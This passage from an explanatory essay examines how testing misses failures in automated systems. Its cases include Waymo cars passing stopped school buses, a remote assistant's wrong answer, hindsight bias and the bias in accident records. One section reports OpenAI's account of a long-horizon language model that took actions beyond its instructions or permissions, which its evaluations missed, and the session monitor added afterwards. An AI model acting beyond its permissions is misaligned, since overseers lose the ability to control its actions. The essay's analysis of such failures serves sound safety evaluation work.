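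Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided in December to issue a formal recall. The corrected software no longer prioritized avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district in Texas told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after the update.

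On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, for a different immediate reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past without a crash while the stop arms were still out.

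By then Waymo knew the hazard very well, and imagining more school bus scenarios would not have helped unless they included a wrong answer from a remote assistant. A search that varies only traffic, speed and weather will not include one, but designers could easily add the assistant's answer as another variable. Coco, the delivery company, would have good reason to do the same, since it attributed one of the Chicago shelter crashes to a remote operator's decision.

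NHTSA has since opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator is still trying to identify the causes of the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell how many came from an incomplete correction and how many from separate causes such as the assistant's answer.

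### A model that worked for longer than its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a language model that the company had trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods without help. During limited internal use, the model sometimes took actions that went beyond its instructions or permissions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures, so the company paused access to the model.

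OpenAI calls the failures novel, but its account leaves unclear whether they were new to its staff or only to its tests. OpenAI does explain why earlier evaluations could miss them. Tests designed for models that work for shorter periods give a model fewer opportunities to take an unwanted action. Judging each action separately can also miss a problem, because every step may look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved.

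Data from earlier models would have been misleading. When those weaker models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, whereas the new one often kept trying. A predictor trained on their data would therefore have had few examples of the failure. A search limited to short tasks would also have found few examples, however many tasks it tried.

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations designed to reflect the length and variety of real use. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. To check the monitoring, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

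The replays tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about. They were not exact repetitions, because the model's behaviour varies and staff could not reconstruct every situation perfectly. OpenAI also reports that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, which is stronger evidence that the lessons carried over to new tasks. In the several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That is encouraging, but several weeks of limited use is a short record for detecting rare failures, and the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account.

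### Why causes look obvious afterwards

In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB wrote that pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk "should be an anticipated safety risk". Few readers would disagree, but they already know what happened. A cause looks more foreseeable in hindsight because people no longer consider what else could have happened.

Suppose again that the delivery company's engineers have listed 100 suspicions, of which only three are real. One of the three is wet glass, and a robot later hits a bus shelter. Before the crash, the 97 false alarms may have looked just as plausible as wet glass, so an investigator who finds "wet glass" on the list can't conclude from that alone that the engineers ignored an obvious warning. To judge them fairly, the investigator has to compare the evidence they had for wet glass at the time with the evidence they had for the other entries.

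Evidence from before an accident is the best protection against hindsight bias. Uber's training exercises and its operators' experience predated the Tempe crash, so the charge of neglect does not depend on knowing the outcome. But Exponent identified the three errors in the Cruise accident afterwards, so they explain the accident without establishing that anyone could reasonably have predicted that combination.

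Hindsight also changes how people describe a cause. "A pedestrian may be in the road" is easy to foresee and covers both the Tempe and San Francisco accidents. It is more useful to check whether a test based on a description written before the accident would have triggered the failure. "A person pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk" might have been enough for Tempe if the test used real sensors or reproduced their errors. "The car hits a pedestrian" would not have been enough for San Francisco, because the tester could have ended the test at the impact.

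### What accident records leave out

Accidents are a biased sample of failure causes, because they include only causes that escaped the methods in use. Suppose two companies each have ten serious accidents, all from different causes. The first started with 100 serious causes and removed 90 through testing. The second started with 20 and removed ten. Their accident counts are the same, but the first company's tests missed 10% of the causes and the second's missed 50%.

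This bias can also make one method look better than another when they are equally good. Suppose there are 100 serious causes of accidents, and human-designed scenarios and guided search would each catch 80% of them, independently of each other. A company that uses only human-designed scenarios then has accidents from the 20 causes they miss. An analyst who studies only those accidents finds that guided search would have caught 16 of the 20 causes, while the human-designed scenarios caught none, so guided search looks better. If the company had used only guided search, the same analysis would have favoured human-designed scenarios by the same margin.

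The Tempe, San Francisco and school bus cases are therefore poor evidence of which method catches more failures. They can show that a particular gap existed, such as a search range that left out wrong answers from remote staff, but not how often designers or models leave such gaps.

Which incidents people hear about also depends on who is watching. Stop-arm cameras on the bus in the January incident recorded six vehicles passing it while it was stopped. Five were other passenger vehicles, but it was the Waymo car that drew a federal investigation. Waymo operates in both Austin and Los Angeles. Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses by early December 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025), while the Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses. The difference could reflect how Waymo's cars behaved, how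 often they met school buses, or how closely each district was checking.

A company can partly correct this bias by keeping a dated list of the causes of serious failures that its tests find before release, along with the method that found each one. It could then compare what human-designed scenarios and guided search each caught and missed.
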